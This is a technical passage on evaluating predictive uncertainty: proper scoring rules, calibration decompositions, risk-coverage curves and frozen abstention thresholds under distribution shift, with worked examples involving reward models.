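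In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) study a related shortcut for language models that judge answers by stating the probability that each is correct. The shortcut treats a change in the share of correct answers between source and target as a sign that the judge's probabilities are no longer calibrated. They prove that the same change is compatible with a calibration error of 0 or of 0.5. For example, suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.25 to half the answers and 0.75 to the rest. The judge is calibrated on a target population where 25% of the first group and 75% of the second are correct. If those two rates are swapped, every probability is off by 0.5, but half of all answers are still correct, so the change from the source is the same.

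The experiments covered thirteen judges and 1,176 transfers between domains such as mathematics, summarization and code. The change in the share of correct answers correlated with transfer failure at 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and at only 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. These estimates are rough because each domain had 40 questions. Measures of ranking don't help either, because recalibration can change calibration greatly without changing the order of the probabilities.

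### What makes a score proper

A *scoring rule* S(p, y) assigns a penalty to the forecast p once the outcome y is known. Lower is better here, though some authors reverse the sign. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule *proper* if forecasters who believe the outcome has distribution q minimize their expected penalty by stating q. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a higher expected penalty.

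Some natural-looking rules fail this condition, including the absolute difference |p − y|, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 60% expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 from stating 60%, but only 0.4 from stating 100%, so exaggerating lowers the expected penalty.

The *Brier score*, (p − y)², uses the squared difference instead. Brier proposed it in 1950, and Waghmare and Ziegel credit him as the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. The proof that it is proper takes two lines. If the event has probability q, the expected score of a forecast p is

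q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the forecast, and (p − q)² is zero only if p = q. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper.

The error rate is also a proper score, but not a strictly proper one. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, point out that it depends only on whether the stated probability is above or below one half. Someone who believes the chance is 60% has the same expected error rate whether they state 51%, 60% or 99%. The two reward models do have different Brier scores, 0.2275 for the uniform model and 0.165 for the varied one.

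### The log score and the continuous ranked probability score

The *log score* is −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. It is strictly proper, and developers commonly train classifiers by minimizing it, usually under the name cross-entropy. The uniform model's average log score is 0.79 and the varied model's is 0.50. The penalty for a wrong prediction has no upper limit. It is 3.0 at confidence 0.95, 6.9 at 0.999, and infinite at 1.

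For numerical outcomes, p(y) is the predictive density at the true value. A common alternative is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

Here F(x) is the predicted probability that the outcome y is at most x, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. The integrand is the Brier score for the event y ≤ x, so the CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds x. It has the same units as the outcome, and it equals the absolute error if the forecast is a single number. The CRPS also equals E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, so a tester can compute it from samples, such as the predictions of an ensemble.

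The log score penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the CRPS does. Response B from earlier had a predicted rating of 9 and a true rating of 4. If its predictive distribution is normal (ignoring that the scale ends at 10), a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a log score of 50.2 and a CRPS of 4.7, while a standard deviation of 3 gives 3.4 for both. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that the log score depends only on the density at the outcome, while the CRPS improves as the forecast puts more probability near the outcome.

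When a test mixes near and far inputs, the average CRPS gives more weight to those with more variable outcomes. A correct normal forecast with standard deviation σ has an expected CRPS of about 0.56σ. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 on familiar responses and 3 on unfamiliar ones, the expected scores are 0.28 and 1.69. In an even mix, the unfamiliar responses then account for 86% of the average, even if every forecast is correct. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) shows that averaging the CRPS can rank models unintuitively, and proposes a standardized version that is still proper. A simpler precaution is to report the CRPS separately for each distance band.

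### Interval coverage, interval width and the Winkler score

Many models output only a prediction interval, from a lower end l to an upper end u, meant to contain the true value with probability 1 − α. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1. Interval coverage shows whether the stated 90% holds on average, and interval width, u − l, shows how precise the predictions are.

A model's intervals can have the right coverage without being useful. To reach about 90% coverage on a ten-point rating scale, a model can output the whole scale for nine responses out of ten and a single arbitrary value for the tenth. These intervals contain no information about any response. Judging intervals by width alone is worse, because a model can then get the best score by always outputting a single point.

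The *Winkler score*, or interval score, combines the two. It is the width plus 2/α times the distance by which the interval misses the true value:

- u − l, if l ≤ y ≤ u
- u − l + (2/α)(l − y), if y < l
- u − l + (2/α)(y − u), if y > u

For a 90% interval from 6 to 8, a true rating of 7 gives a score of 2. A true rating of 5 misses the interval by one point and gives a score of 2 + 20 × 1 = 22.

The factor 2/α makes the score proper. Suppose a forecaster raises the upper end by a small amount d. The width grows by d, while the penalty shrinks by 2d/α if the outcome lies above the interval. The change lowers the expected score only if the outcome lies above with probability greater than α/2. The best upper end therefore has probability α/2 above it, and by the same argument the best lower end has α/2 below it, so a 90% interval should leave out 5% on each side. *When Stress Tests Miss the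 Risk* (2026) describes the interval score as testing the forecast at these two quantiles, whereas the CRPS tests it at all of them.

The table compares four hypothetical sets of 90% intervals for the same far responses.

| Intervals | Interval coverage | Mean width | Mean miss, if outside | Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 70% | 2 | 1.0 | 8 |
| Wide | 90% | 5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Whole scale | 100% | 10 | none | 10 |
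| Whole scale for nine in ten, a single value for the rest | 90% | 9 | 2.0 | 13 |

The last set has exactly the right interval coverage and the worst score. Coverage and width are still worth reporting next to the Winkler score because they show why a score is poor. If coverage drops from 90% near the training data to 70% far away while the width stays at 2, the model's intervals did not widen as its errors grew.

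### Splitting the Brier score

A single score cannot show whether a forecaster is miscalibrated or merely uninformed. The identity from the proof separates the two. Let q be the true frequency of the event among all cases that receive the forecast p, and let r be the overall frequency, or base rate. Averaging the identity over all forecasts gives

Brier = E[(p − q)²] + E[q(1 − q)].

The average of q is r, so the average of q² is r² plus the variance of q. Substituting this into the last term gives

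Brier = E[(p − q)²] − Var(q) + r(1 − r).

The first term, *calibration*, is the squared calibration error. Var(q) is the *resolution*, which measures how far the forecasts separate cases where the event is likely from cases where it is unlikely. The last term, r(1 − r), is the *outcome variance*, which depends on the population and not on the forecaster. Meteorologists call the terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty.

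Suppose events have a base rate of 0.6. One forecaster always predicts 0.6. Another predicts 0.95 for half the events, whose true rate is 0.9, and 0.25 for the other half, whose true rate is 0.3.

| Forecast | ECE | Calibration term | Resolution | Outcome variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.95 or 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.1525 |

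The constant forecast has the better ECE, although it does not distinguish between cases. The other forecaster is overconfident, with probabilities five points too high for the likely cases and five points too low for the unlikely ones. This adds 0.0025 to the Brier score, but separating the two groups subtracts 0.09. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, note that setting every confidence to a model's overall accuracy brings its ECE to zero, using no other information from the labels, and that people could use this to win benchmarks. Afrin and Shihab made the Brier and log scores their main measures, and the ECE a secondary one, so that such a predictor would not look strong.

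Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derives the same kind of split for every strictly proper score on a finite set of outcomes. He also proves that if one forecaster has all the information in another's forecasts, the first forecaster's resolution is at least as high. The first forecaster can still get a worse total score, since poor calibration can outweigh better information.

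### Why scores from different populations are hard to compare

A model's score can be worse on unfamiliar inputs even if its calibration is not. Suppose a reward model is 90% confident on familiar pairs and right on 90% of them, and 60% confident on unfamiliar pairs and right on 60% of them. It is perfectly calibrated on both, but its Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.24 because the unfamiliar pairs are harder to predict.

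The Brier score can also improve while calibration gets worse. If the model gives 0.8 to a third group of pairs and is right on 95% of them, it is underconfident by 15 points. Its score on this group is 0.0225 + 0.0475 = 0.07, which is better than the 0.09 on familiar pairs.

A tester also cannot judge a score by its distance from zero. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that the lowest attainable score depends on how random the outcomes are, which is usually unknown. If people split 60 to 40 on every pair for reasons no model could predict, the best possible Brier score is 0.24.

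Outcome variance is one source of these differences, and its value depends on which event the tester analyses. If the event is "the model is right", the base rate is the accuracy, so the outcome variance is 0.09 for the familiar pairs and 0.24 for the unfamiliar ones, and resolution is zero in both groups. If the event is "people prefer the first response" and the order of the responses is random, the base rate is always 0.5 and the outcome variance is always 0.25. The same rise in the score then comes from a fall in resolution, from 0.16 to 0.01. The Brier score is the same for both events but its components differ, so a reported decomposition means little unless the tester names the event.

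Some evaluators divide a forecast's score by the score of a reference forecast, such as the base rate, to get a *skill score*. This makes populations look more comparable, but *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* notes that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

Comparing two models on the same inputs avoids the problem of outcome variance, because that variance is the same for both. The choice of score still matters because, as Waghmare and Ziegel stress, different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

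### A few confident errors

The Brier score and the log score can rank the same two models differently. Suppose two reward models are each right on 900 of 1,000 unfamiliar pairs. The cautious model always gives confidence 0.9. The bold model gives confidence 0.99999 on 500 pairs, of which it gets 490 right, and 0.82 on the other 500, of which it gets 410 right. The bold model has the better Brier score, 0.084 against 0.090, but the worse log score, 0.351 against 0.325. Its ten most confident errors are 1% of the pairs but account for a third of its log score.

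Whether a tester wants the log score's heavy penalty for confident errors depends on the use. An agent that avoids uncertain options will act on the predictions that the model rates as nearly certain, so ten errors at a stated risk of 1 in 100,000 are a serious failure, and the log score makes them visible. But ten wrong labels can make a good model look just as bad. Testers should check the labels of the most heavily penalized cases by hand before drawing conclusions from a log score.

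Testers also need a rule for probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Afrin and Shihab keep all probabilities at least one millionth away from 0 and 1, which caps the log score's penalty for one error at 13.8. A margin of one thousandth would cap it at 6.9. If a model makes many errors at full confidence, its log score depends largely on this margin, so the score is hard to interpret if the margin isn't reported.

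Even a strictly proper score can miss errors about very rare outcomes. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that for any distribution there is another with different tail behaviour whose expected score is arbitrarily close to that of the first. A good average CRPS is therefore weak evidence that a model is right to give a disastrous outcome a probability of one in a million. Forecasters of extreme weather use weighted scores that emphasise high-impact outcomes, but these scores still need examples of such outcomes.

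### Isolating calibration with target labels

To separate calibration from difficulty, a tester can ask how much the score would improve if someone replaced each stated probability with the best possible substitute. For any proper score S, as Berta and colleagues showed, the calibration error is

E[S(p, Y)] − min over g of E[S(g(p), Y)],

where g is any function that turns a stated probability into a new one. The best g replaces each p with the true frequency q. With the Brier score, the difference is the calibration term from the split above. For the uniform model, the best g turns 0.95 into 0.75, which lowers the Brier score from 0.2275 to 0.1875. The calibration term is therefore 0.04, the square of its 20-point overconfidence. The varied model gains nothing from recalibration and stays at 0.165. The remaining difference of 0.0225 between the models is the varied model's resolution, which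 no recalibration could give the uniform model, because it assigns the same number to every pair.

With real data, the tester must estimate q. If the model never gives the same probability twice, the observed frequency at each value is 0 or 1. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that resolution and outcome variance then cancel, so the calibration term equals the whole score and the split is useless. Dimitriadis and colleagues solve this with isotonic regression, which pools neighbouring predictions until the event frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. They define miscalibration as the original score minus the score after this recalibration.

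They applied the method to 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from the summer of 2016. The ensemble system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast equal to the observed frequency of rain. But its miscalibration was 0.066, so recalibration would bring its score to 0.200. Two other forecasts had better original scores, 0.234 and 0.232, but recalibration would bring them only to 0.212 and 0.214. The European system had separated wet days from dry ones better than either, but its miscalibration had hidden this in the original scores.

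These estimates somewhat overstate the benefit of recalibration because the method fits and scores g on the same 86 days, so even a calibrated forecast would seem to improve a little. Fitting g on some labels and scoring it on others, as Berta and colleagues do in V-ECE, removes this bias. With few labels, a function with one or two parameters is usually safer than isotonic regression, which also assumes that the event never becomes less frequent as the stated probability rises.

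The labels must come from the target, since g describes how stated probabilities relate to outcomes there. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without assumptions about the target, no procedure that uses labeled source data and unlabeled target inputs can guarantee calibration. For some pairs of target populations that look identical without labels, every procedure has a calibration error of at least 0.25 on at least one of the two. For example, suppose people prefer the first response 75% of the time in one population and 25% of the time in the other, whatever the responses are. A stated probability of 0.5 is off by 0.25 in both, and any other value is further off in one of them. Reweighted source labels can replace target labels only under covariate shift, which source data alone cannot confirm.

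Even a few target labels can help repair calibration. In the same experiments, Afrin and Shihab used 16 target labels to fit temperature scaling, which adjusts all confidences with one parameter. Its harm rate was 9%, compared with 34% for two-parameter Platt scaling fitted on source labels. Because the methods also differ, the labels alone may not explain the gap. Their formal test for rejecting a transferred recalibration, which uses the change in accuracy, had only 13% power even with 1,024 labels. Target labels were much more useful for fitting a recalibration directly than for detecting failure indirectly.

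### What properness does not promise

Properness concerns an average over a population. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, when forecasts depend on an input, a strictly proper score has its lowest expected value if and only if the forecast is correct at almost every input *in that population*. Inputs with zero probability don't affect the average, so two reward models can have the same expected score on the source even if one gives 99% and the other 1% to the same 800-word response from the earlier example.

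Training on a proper score has the same limit. Mucsányi and colleagues explain that it encourages a model to match the frequencies in its training set but guarantees nothing about inputs from outside the training distribution. Even within the training population, a match isn't guaranteed if the model is too simple to represent the true probabilities. With unlimited data, training such a model produces a compromise that favors the most common inputs, and its errors on other inputs may be large.

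Inputs that are rare in the test set affect the average score only slightly more than inputs that are absent from it. The Brier score of a single yes/no forecast is at most 1, so if one test input in 10,000 resembles the responses an optimizer will select, being completely wrong on all such inputs raises the average score by at most 0.0001.

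## Selective prediction and risk-coverage curves

In *selective prediction*, a model answers some inputs and abstains on the rest. The agent in the previous section relied on this when it acted only if the reward model's confidence was at least 0.8. Abstaining helped the agent with the varied model but not with the uniform one, whose confidence was the same on every pair.

A selective predictor consists of a model, a confidence score for each prediction, and a threshold. The score can be the largest class probability, the agreement within an ensemble, or any other number meant to be higher when the model is more likely to be right. The model answers if the score reaches the threshold. The *answer rate* is the share of inputs it answers, and the *selective risk* is the error rate among those inputs.

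Researchers call the answer rate "coverage", which is a different quantity from interval coverage. "5% risk at 70% coverage" means that the model answered 70% of the inputs and got 5% of those wrong.

### Building the curve

To build a *risk-coverage curve*, a tester sorts labeled predictions from most to least confident, computes the error rate on the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, and plots each error rate against the answer rate. Each point corresponds to one threshold, and the last point is the model's ordinary error rate. If the score is informative, the curve tends to rise from left to right.

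Suppose two reward models each make ten predictions and get two wrong. The *split* model's errors are its most and least confident predictions, ranked 1st and 10th. The *middle* model's errors are ranked 5th and 6th. The table also shows the generalized risk, which is the number of errors among answered inputs divided by ten, the total number of inputs.

| Answered | Selective risk, split | Selective risk, middle | Generalized risk, split | Generalized risk, middle |
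|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.303 | 0.149 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC) is the average selective risk. A lower AURC is better, and the middle model has the lowest. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) interpret AURC as the expected selective risk when the answer rate is chosen uniformly at random.

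AURC depends on the model's accuracy as well as on how well the score ranks the errors. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, isolate the ranking with a normalized version:

normalized AURC = (AURC − AURC_best) / (AURC_random − AURC_best).

AURC_best is the value if every error were ranked last. AURC_random is the expected value if the model abstained at random, and it equals the model's error rate. A perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1. In the example, AURC_best is 0.031 and AURC_random is 0.2, so the middle model scores 0.70 and the split model scores 1.61, which is worse than random.

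Jürgens and colleagues used this measure to compare confidence scores for a neural network that identifies molecules from mass spectra. For an ensemble's top guess, the entropy of the averaged prediction scored 0.35, the largest probability 0.37, and the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty alone 0.44. Two measures of distance from the training data scored 0.98 and 0.99, so abstaining on the most unfamiliar spectra was hardly better than abstaining at random. Jürgens and colleagues measured distance in the network's internal representation, which they suggest need not reflect how hard a spectrum is to identify.

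### The area under the generalized curve

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to averaging selective risk over thresholds. Selective risk is the chance that a prediction is wrong *given that the model answered*. They argue that a comparison across all thresholds should instead use the *generalized risk*, which is the chance that the model answers an input and gets it wrong. The average of the generalized risk over all answer rates is the *area under the generalized risk-coverage curve* (AUGRC).

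AUGRC depends only on accuracy and on the *failure-ranking AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. If acc is the accuracy, then

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)².

The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is the probability that, for two inputs drawn at random, the model gets the first one wrong and is more confident on it than on the second. It lies between 0 and 0.5, and raising either accuracy or AUROC while holding the other fixed always lowers it.

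The split and middle models both have eight correct predictions and two errors, which makes 16 pairs of one correct prediction and one error. In both models, the correct prediction has the higher confidence in eight of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.5, the value for a random ranking. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.10. The average in the table is 0.11 because it treats the curve as ten steps. The difference is (1 − acc)/(2N) for N predictions, which is negligible on large test sets.

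### How much a confident error should count

AURC and AUGRC disagree about the two models because they weight errors differently. An error with rank t counts at every point where the model answers at least t inputs. It therefore adds (1/N)(1/t + … + 1/N) to AURC and (N − t + 1)/N² to AUGRC. With ten predictions, an error on the most confident prediction adds 0.293 to AURC and 0.10 to AUGRC, while an error on the least confident adds 0.01 to both.

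The gap matters more on larger test sets. With 500 predictions, the most confident error counts about ten times as much as a median one in AURC, but only twice as much in AUGRC. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) shows that, as the test set grows, an error's weight in AURC approaches −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of inputs with lower confidence. This weight averages 1, but it is 4.6 at the 99th percentile of confidence and grows without bound as G approaches 1. The paper also shows that AURC estimates from finite samples are generally biased.

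Because of this weighting, a model can have a better AURC than another despite lower accuracy and a lower AUROC. Suppose a third model gets three of ten predictions wrong, and these rank 4th, 5th and 6th. Its accuracy is 70% and its AUROC is 0.43, compared with 80% and 0.5 for the split model. Its AURC is still better, at 0.259 against 0.303. The split model has the better AUGRC, at 0.11 against 0.18.

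Traub and colleagues found a real case on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, in which the confidence score with lower accuracy and worse ranking had the better AURC. That score was the entropy of dropout predictions. The other came from a classifier trained to assign some probability to abstaining on uncertain images. They attribute the result to a few of this classifier's 446 errors, which it made with very high confidence on ambiguous or mislabeled images. Among thirteen scores, the classifier's score placed eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of six datasets.

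AURC's heavy weight on confident errors is easier to defend if a system acts only on its most confident predictions. If an agent acts on the top 40%, it makes no mistakes with the middle model, but one in four of its actions is wrong with the split model. The two models have the same AUGRC because the split model's other error is ranked last, but this doesn't help the agent, which never acts on that prediction. AURC correctly ranks the middle model as better for this agent.

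But AURC also averages over answer rates from 50% to 100%, which this agent never uses. If the tester knows the answer rate, selective risk at that rate is a better measure than either area. Traub and colleagues accept this and recommend AUGRC for comparing methods when the threshold is unknown. They also suggest restricting AUGRC to the relevant range of answer rates. Their objection to AURC is convincing for general benchmarks, particularly when some labels are wrong, but weaker for an agent that seeks options the model is nearly certain about, because the errors AURC weights most heavily are the ones this agent will act on.

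Measuring selective risk at low coverage takes many labels. If a model answers 1% of 10,000 labeled inputs and gets two of those 100 answers wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its selective risk runs from about 0.2% to 7%. As with the log score, a tester should check the labels of the most confident errors by hand.

### Ranking errors and stating correct probabilities

A risk-coverage curve uses only the order of the confidence scores, so it cannot show whether the model is calibrated. Suppose a model assigns confidence 0.999 to 800 correct predictions and 0.99 to 200 wrong ones. Its ranking is perfect, so its normalized AURC is 0, even though it assigns 99% confidence to predictions that are all wrong. Conversely, the constant forecasts described earlier are calibrated but do not help anyone decide when to abstain.

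When an agent subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, its choice depends on the size of the stated uncertainties as well as their order. The agent from the first section picked response A, with a score of 6, over response B, with a score of 3, when the model gave B a suitably large standard deviation. If the model understates both standard deviations by a factor of ten, the scores become 6.9 and 8.4, and the agent picks B. The risk-coverage curve is the same in both cases because the order of the uncertainties doesn't change.

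Papers sometimes treat a falling risk-coverage curve as evidence of calibration. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) tested six language models on two scientific benchmarks. A separate model judged whether the evidence supported or contradicted each claim, and the system abstained when that judgment was weak. They did not measure calibration error, but wrote that risk-coverage curves "implicitly characterize calibration among accepted predictions" because risk fell as the systems answered fewer questions. A falling curve shows that the score helps to rank errors, but not that a score of 0.9 corresponds to 90% accuracy.

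In their own results, the ranking also did not always help. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, abstaining on the least confident fifth of inputs raised the error rate for all six models, from 51.5% to 56.0% for GPT-4o mini, for example. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the same step lowered the error rate for every model.

Franc and colleagues study three goals: minimizing the total cost of errors and abstentions, answering as many inputs as possible while keeping risk below a target, and minimizing risk while answering a required fraction of inputs. The best rule for all three is to answer the inputs with the lowest true probability of error. A score that ranks inputs in this order is therefore enough to apply this rule once the threshold is known, though ties at the threshold may require a random choice.

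The threshold depends on the goal. If the goal is to minimize expected loss, and an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of 0.2, the model should answer whenever its probability of error is below 20%. This rule stays the same when the population changes, but applying it requires correct probabilities. If the goal is a target risk, the threshold depends on which inputs occur, because some inputs with an error probability above the target are acceptable as long as enough safer ones offset them.

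### Thresholds chosen with hindsight

A risk-coverage curve shows what every threshold would have achieved on the test set. In deployment, someone has to choose one threshold before seeing the outcomes, usually with labels from the source distribution, so a good curve on the target distribution shows only that a good threshold exists there.

Suppose a developer wants a reward model to be wrong on at most 10% of the pairs it answers. On 1,000 source pairs, the model gives each pair a confidence of 0.95, 0.85 or 0.6, and is calibrated at each level. The developer sets the threshold at 0.8, which gives a risk of 8.8% at an answer rate of 80%. The table shows the results of this threshold on the source set and on three hypothetical target sets of 1,000 pairs each.

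| Test set | Errors at 0.95 | Errors at 0.85 | Errors at 0.6 | Answer rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 25 of 500 | 45 of 300 | 80 of 200 | 80% | 8.8% |
| Harder mix | 5 of 100 | 75 of 500 | 160 of 400 | 60% | 13.3% |
| Lower accuracy | 100 of 500 | 90 of 300 | 100 of 200 | 80% | 23.8% |
| Lower confidence | 10 of 200 | 15 of 100 | 280 of 700 | 30% | 8.3% |

With the harder mix, the model misses the target risk even though it is still perfectly calibrated. On the source, the pairs at 0.95 offset the 15% error rate of the pairs at 0.85, but the harder mix has too few pairs at 0.95 to do this. With hindsight, a threshold of 0.9 would have given a risk of 5% at an answer rate of 10%. In the lower-accuracy set, the answer rate is the same as on the source, but the risk is nearly three times as high and no threshold could bring it below 20%. In the lower-confidence set,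 the threshold keeps the risk below the target, but the model answers fewer than half as many pairs as on the source.

A threshold can fail even if the curve does not change. Suppose the target contains the same pairs as the source with the same errors, but the model's confidences have risen from 0.95, 0.85 and 0.6 to 0.98, 0.92 and 0.82. The ranking stays the same, so the risk-coverage curve, AURC and AUGRC do too. But every pair now passes the threshold of 0.8, and the risk is 15%.

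The quality of the ranking can change too. On CAMELYON-17, a set of medical tissue images, Traub and colleagues compared the largest class probability with a score that used dropout and a special training loss. The dropout-based score had the better AUGRC on familiar images (0.0035 against 0.0081) but a much worse one on images from a shifted distribution (0.149 against 0.091). These figures combine accuracy and ranking over all thresholds, so they do not show how a threshold chosen on the familiar images would have performed.

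### Testing a frozen threshold

The direct test is to choose the threshold on source labels, freeze it, and then measure the answer rate and selective risk on the target. The tester should report both figures next to their source values, because either can look good while the other gets worse. The full target curve should also be reported, since it shows whether another threshold would have met the desired risk. If one would have, the ranking is still useful and the threshold needs resetting. If none would have, as in the lower-accuracy example, a new threshold cannot help.

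The answer rate needs no target labels, so a developer can monitor it continuously. A large change is a warning, but a stable rate doesn't rule out a problem, as the lower-accuracy example shows. To estimate selective risk, the tester needs labels only for answered inputs and can spend the whole labeling budget on a random sample of them. The estimate still needs an interval. In the lower-confidence example, 25 errors in 300 answers give a risk of 8.3% with a margin of about three percentage points, so the true risk could be above 10%.

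A threshold chosen to meet the target risk exactly on source data can miss it on new data through sampling error alone. Jürgens and colleagues guard against this with an algorithm called *selection with guaranteed risk*. It computes an upper confidence bound on the selective risk at each of a series of thresholds, then picks the threshold with the highest answer rate among those whose bound is below the target. They allowed a 0.1% chance that the true risk would exceed the target. The system kept up to 87% of the spectra when the target risk was 50% and success meant having the right molecule among the top 20 candidates. The measured risk stayed below every target they tested.

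The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which roughly means that the labeled examples used to set the threshold come from the same population as the later inputs. Jürgens and colleagues met this condition by setting the threshold on half of the test set and measuring risk on the other half. The test molecules all differed structurally from the training molecules, so the experiment shows that a threshold can be reliable on unfamiliar inputs if it is set on labeled examples from the same population. The experiment did not test a threshold set on source data. Under covariate shift, weighted conformal prediction can set abstention rules by reweighting labeled source examples.

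### When the input loses evidence

In some shifts, the question stays the same but the model has less evidence. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested this on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a multimodal model from Google, received up to 18 frames of each video and stated its confidence with each answer. Ortiz then repeated the questions with only six frames and applied the same confidence thresholds.

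| Threshold | Answer rate, 18 frames | Risk, 18 frames | Answer rate, 6 frames | Risk, 6 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 87.7% | 17.9% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% | 53.7% | 9.3% |

The frozen threshold of 0.71 kept the risk nearly constant, but the model answered fewer questions. The 9.3% risk is based on 161 answers, which gives a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so a moderate increase in risk could have gone unnoticed.

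Ortiz nevertheless concludes that the model's stated confidence does not show when it lacks evidence, because the number of frames fell by two thirds while average confidence fell only from 0.832 to 0.804 and the median stayed at 0.9. But calibration requires confidence to follow accuracy, not the number of frames. Accuracy on all valid answers fell by only 3.8 points, from 76.4% to 72.6%, so a fall of 2.8 points in confidence is not far from what calibration would require. Ortiz illustrates the failure with a question about two dogs, which the model answered correctly with 18 frames and wrongly with six, but its confidence in the wrong answer was 0.70, so a threshold of 0.71 would have rejected it.

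A second experiment gives better support for Ortiz's concern. The model answered with a single letter, and Ortiz took its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the five options. With the full set of frames, average confidence was 87.1% and accuracy was 82.4%. With only the first half of each video, confidence was 86.1% but accuracy fell to 77.3%, so overconfidence grew from 4.7 to 8.8 points. With only the second half, overconfidence was 8.5 points. Differences of about four points are close to the limit of what 300 questions can detect, but overconfidence increased with both halves.

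These results come from one model and one benchmark, and other kinds of shift may affect thresholds differently. Ortiz cites Kamath and colleagues (2020), who found that abstention based on class probabilities failed when questions came from unfamiliar domains. Ortiz also cites Heng and Soh (2025), who reported that abstention was more robust under covariate shift when scores combined the model's outputs with distance from the training data. The weak performance of distance alone in the mass-spectrum experiment is consistent with this finding, because a score that ranks errors poorly by itself can still add useful information to another score.

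## Testing whether uncertainty reflects what the model has not learned

The first section described a reward model that predicts 50% both for pairs of equally good poems and for pairs of mathematical proofs it cannot judge. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of each. People split evenly over every pair of poems, but in every pair of proofs, one is correct and everybody prefers it. A tester puts the responses in random order and collects one label per pair. People prefer the first response in about 500 pairs of each kind, so the model is calibrated on both. Its Brier score is also 0.25 on both, because it always predicts 50%. Neither measure distinguishes uncertainty that matches real disagreement, as with the poems, from uncertainty that comes from the model's ignorance, as with the proofs.

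### Regret

*Regret* separates the two cases. It is a model's expected loss at an input minus the expected loss of the best possible predictor. As shown earlier, a forecast p has an expected Brier score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q) if the true probability is q. The best possible predictor forecasts q and has an expected score of q(1 − q), so the model's regret is (p − q)², which is 0 for the poems and 0.25 for the proofs. When a model predicts a rating and the loss is squared error, its regret is the squared difference between the predicted rating and the true mean rating.

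Calibration compares the forecast p with the outcome frequency among all inputs that receive p, whereas regret compares p with the true probability q at each input. The average Brier regret is therefore the squared calibration error plus the variance of q among inputs with the same forecast. For the proofs, the calibration error is zero and this variance is 0.25.

No model can compute its own regret, because that requires q, but an exact Bayesian model can compute the average regret over its posterior. Suppose the posterior gives equal weight to two functions, which put the probability at 0.9 and 0.5, so the model forecasts 0.7. Whichever function is true, the Brier regret is 0.04, which is also the variance of the two probabilities. Under the log score, the regret is 0.116 if the first function is true and 0.087 if the second is. The average, 0.102, is the *mutual information*, the epistemic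 part of the usual entropy formula.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version of both results. The match holds only on average over the posterior, so it depends on the model's assumptions. If the true probability is 0.2, which neither function gives, the regret is 0.25 but the posterior variance is still 0.04.

A tester who knows q can evaluate such an estimate with a *regret-coverage curve*, which is like a risk-coverage curve but plots the average regret on answered inputs instead of the error rate. The tester can normalize the area under it in the same way.

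### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

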